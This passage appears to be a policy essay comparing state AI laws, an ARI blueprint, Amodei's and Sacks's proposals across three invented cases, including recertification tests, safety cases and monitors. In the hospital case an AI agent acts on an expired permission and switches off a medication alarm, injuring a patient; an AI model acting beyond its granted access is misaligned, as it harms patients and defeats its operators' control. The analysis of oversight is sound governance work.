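The three cases below are invented. In the first, an accounting agent makes a minor, reproducible error in reading the dates on some invoices. In the second, a hospital agent switches off a medication alarm and a patient is injured, and the cause of the failure is known. In the third, a new model gives novices practical help in making a pathogen, but only in a controlled test, and no one has yet been harmed.

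| Case | US state laws | ARI's blueprint | Amodei's proposal | Sacks's approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice dates | No report | Outside the five risk areas | Outside the main risks tested | Company pays for losses it is liable for |
| Hospital alarm | Report if it counts as a critical incident | Incident report, examination and possibly an emergency order | Disclosure if serious, and possibly a block | Patient or hospital sues |
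| Pathogen help | Publish the assessment, then release unless the company's own framework forbids it | Stop until safeguards meet the standard | Government may block release | No claim until someone suffers harm |

The agent reads 3 April as 4 March on invoices from British suppliers, so it pays them on the wrong day. A customer reports the software version, supplies an invoice and shows that the agent made the mistake in all ten runs. That is enough to require the company to respond, and nobody needs to show that the agent is worse than a human accountant overall.

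The company should warn customers and turn off automatic payment for invoices with ambiguous dates. Everything else can continue, because the error is reversible and easy to isolate. Before turning the function back on, the company should test the new version on many such invoices from different suppliers. Testing 3,000 would cost little, and if the agent read them all correctly, the company could be 95% confident that its error rate on such invoices was below about 0.1%. No regulator has to restore permission because none withdrew it. The rules hardly differ here, and requiring official approval would add cost without preventing much harm.

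The agent installs software updates at 200 hospitals. At one of them, it treats an expired permission as valid and switches off the alarm during an update. A patient then receives a dangerous dose. The records show the cause, and every copy of the agent runs the same code.

The developer must act first by reporting the failure, warning the other hospitals and stopping its agents from changing live clinical systems. One failure is enough evidence to require this because engineers know the cause. If the agents cause fewer outages than human technicians, that is a good reason to keep the restriction narrow and still let them prepare updates for a technician to check and install.

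To regain permission, the developer should have to persuade the hospital regulator that the repair works. The developer could recreate the original conditions on a copy of a hospital's system, then vary the permissions and the equipment. If the agent handled 300 independent trials without a failure, the developer could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 1%. The regulator might want a much lower rate for alarms that protect patients, and could require a technician to approve the agent's actions at a few hospitals before allowing it to work alone.

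The competing rules leave gaps in this case. SB 53 counts an injury from loss of control of a model as a critical incident, but officials might classify an expired permission as an ordinary software fault, which the developer would not have to report. ARI's emergency order could stop the agents quickly, but the government would have to ask a court to keep the order in force. Amodei's proposed power to block a model could be much too broad if it also stopped the model from writing letters and checking spreadsheets. A lawsuit could compensate the patient, and fear of more lawsuits might make the developer act at once, but neither would guarantee that the other 199 hospitals were safe the next morning.

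**The dangerous capability.** In a test, 12 of 30 novices with access to the model complete the main steps of a harmless exercise that stands in for making a pathogen. One of 30 succeeds with an ordinary internet search. Nobody has suffered harm, and the developer hasn't released the model.

The developer must stop the planned release and notify officials. The test is enough evidence to restrict the model, because waiting for an attack would defeat the purpose of the rule. The developer should be able to rebut that evidence, for instance by showing that the test leaves out the hardest laboratory work. A small test with no successes would not be enough. If none of 30 novices succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, and a model with millions of users might reach many people who want to try.

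Meanwhile, the developer should keep the weights secure and restrict public access and internal use. Vetted vaccine researchers could still use the model under supervision, much as the government let cybersecurity defenders use Mythos 5. This would preserve some of the benefit while the developer works on its safeguards.

Permission should return in stages. Before widening access, the developer would present a safety case showing that skilled testers could not get past the safeguards within an agreed time, that monitors detected planted attempts, and that theft of the weights was unlikely. Publishing the weights would require stronger evidence, since the developer could never recall them and anyone could try to remove the safeguards. A substantial change to the model or its tools would require a new review.

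The proposals differ most on this case. State laws and Sacks's approach could leave the decision to the developer, while ARI's blueprint would stop the model. Amodei's proposal could do either, depending on which version legislators adopted.

The Patriot Post's worry about officials who block a model without showing imminent danger applies here. But showing imminent danger would usually require identifying someone who was about to make a pathogen, and by then many others might have the same help. Publishing the tests in advance and setting a deadline for a decision would protect the developer better. If officials missed the deadline, they would have to justify the continued restriction to a judge. The developer would still have to show that its safeguards worked, but the agency could not ban the model simply by delaying its decision.
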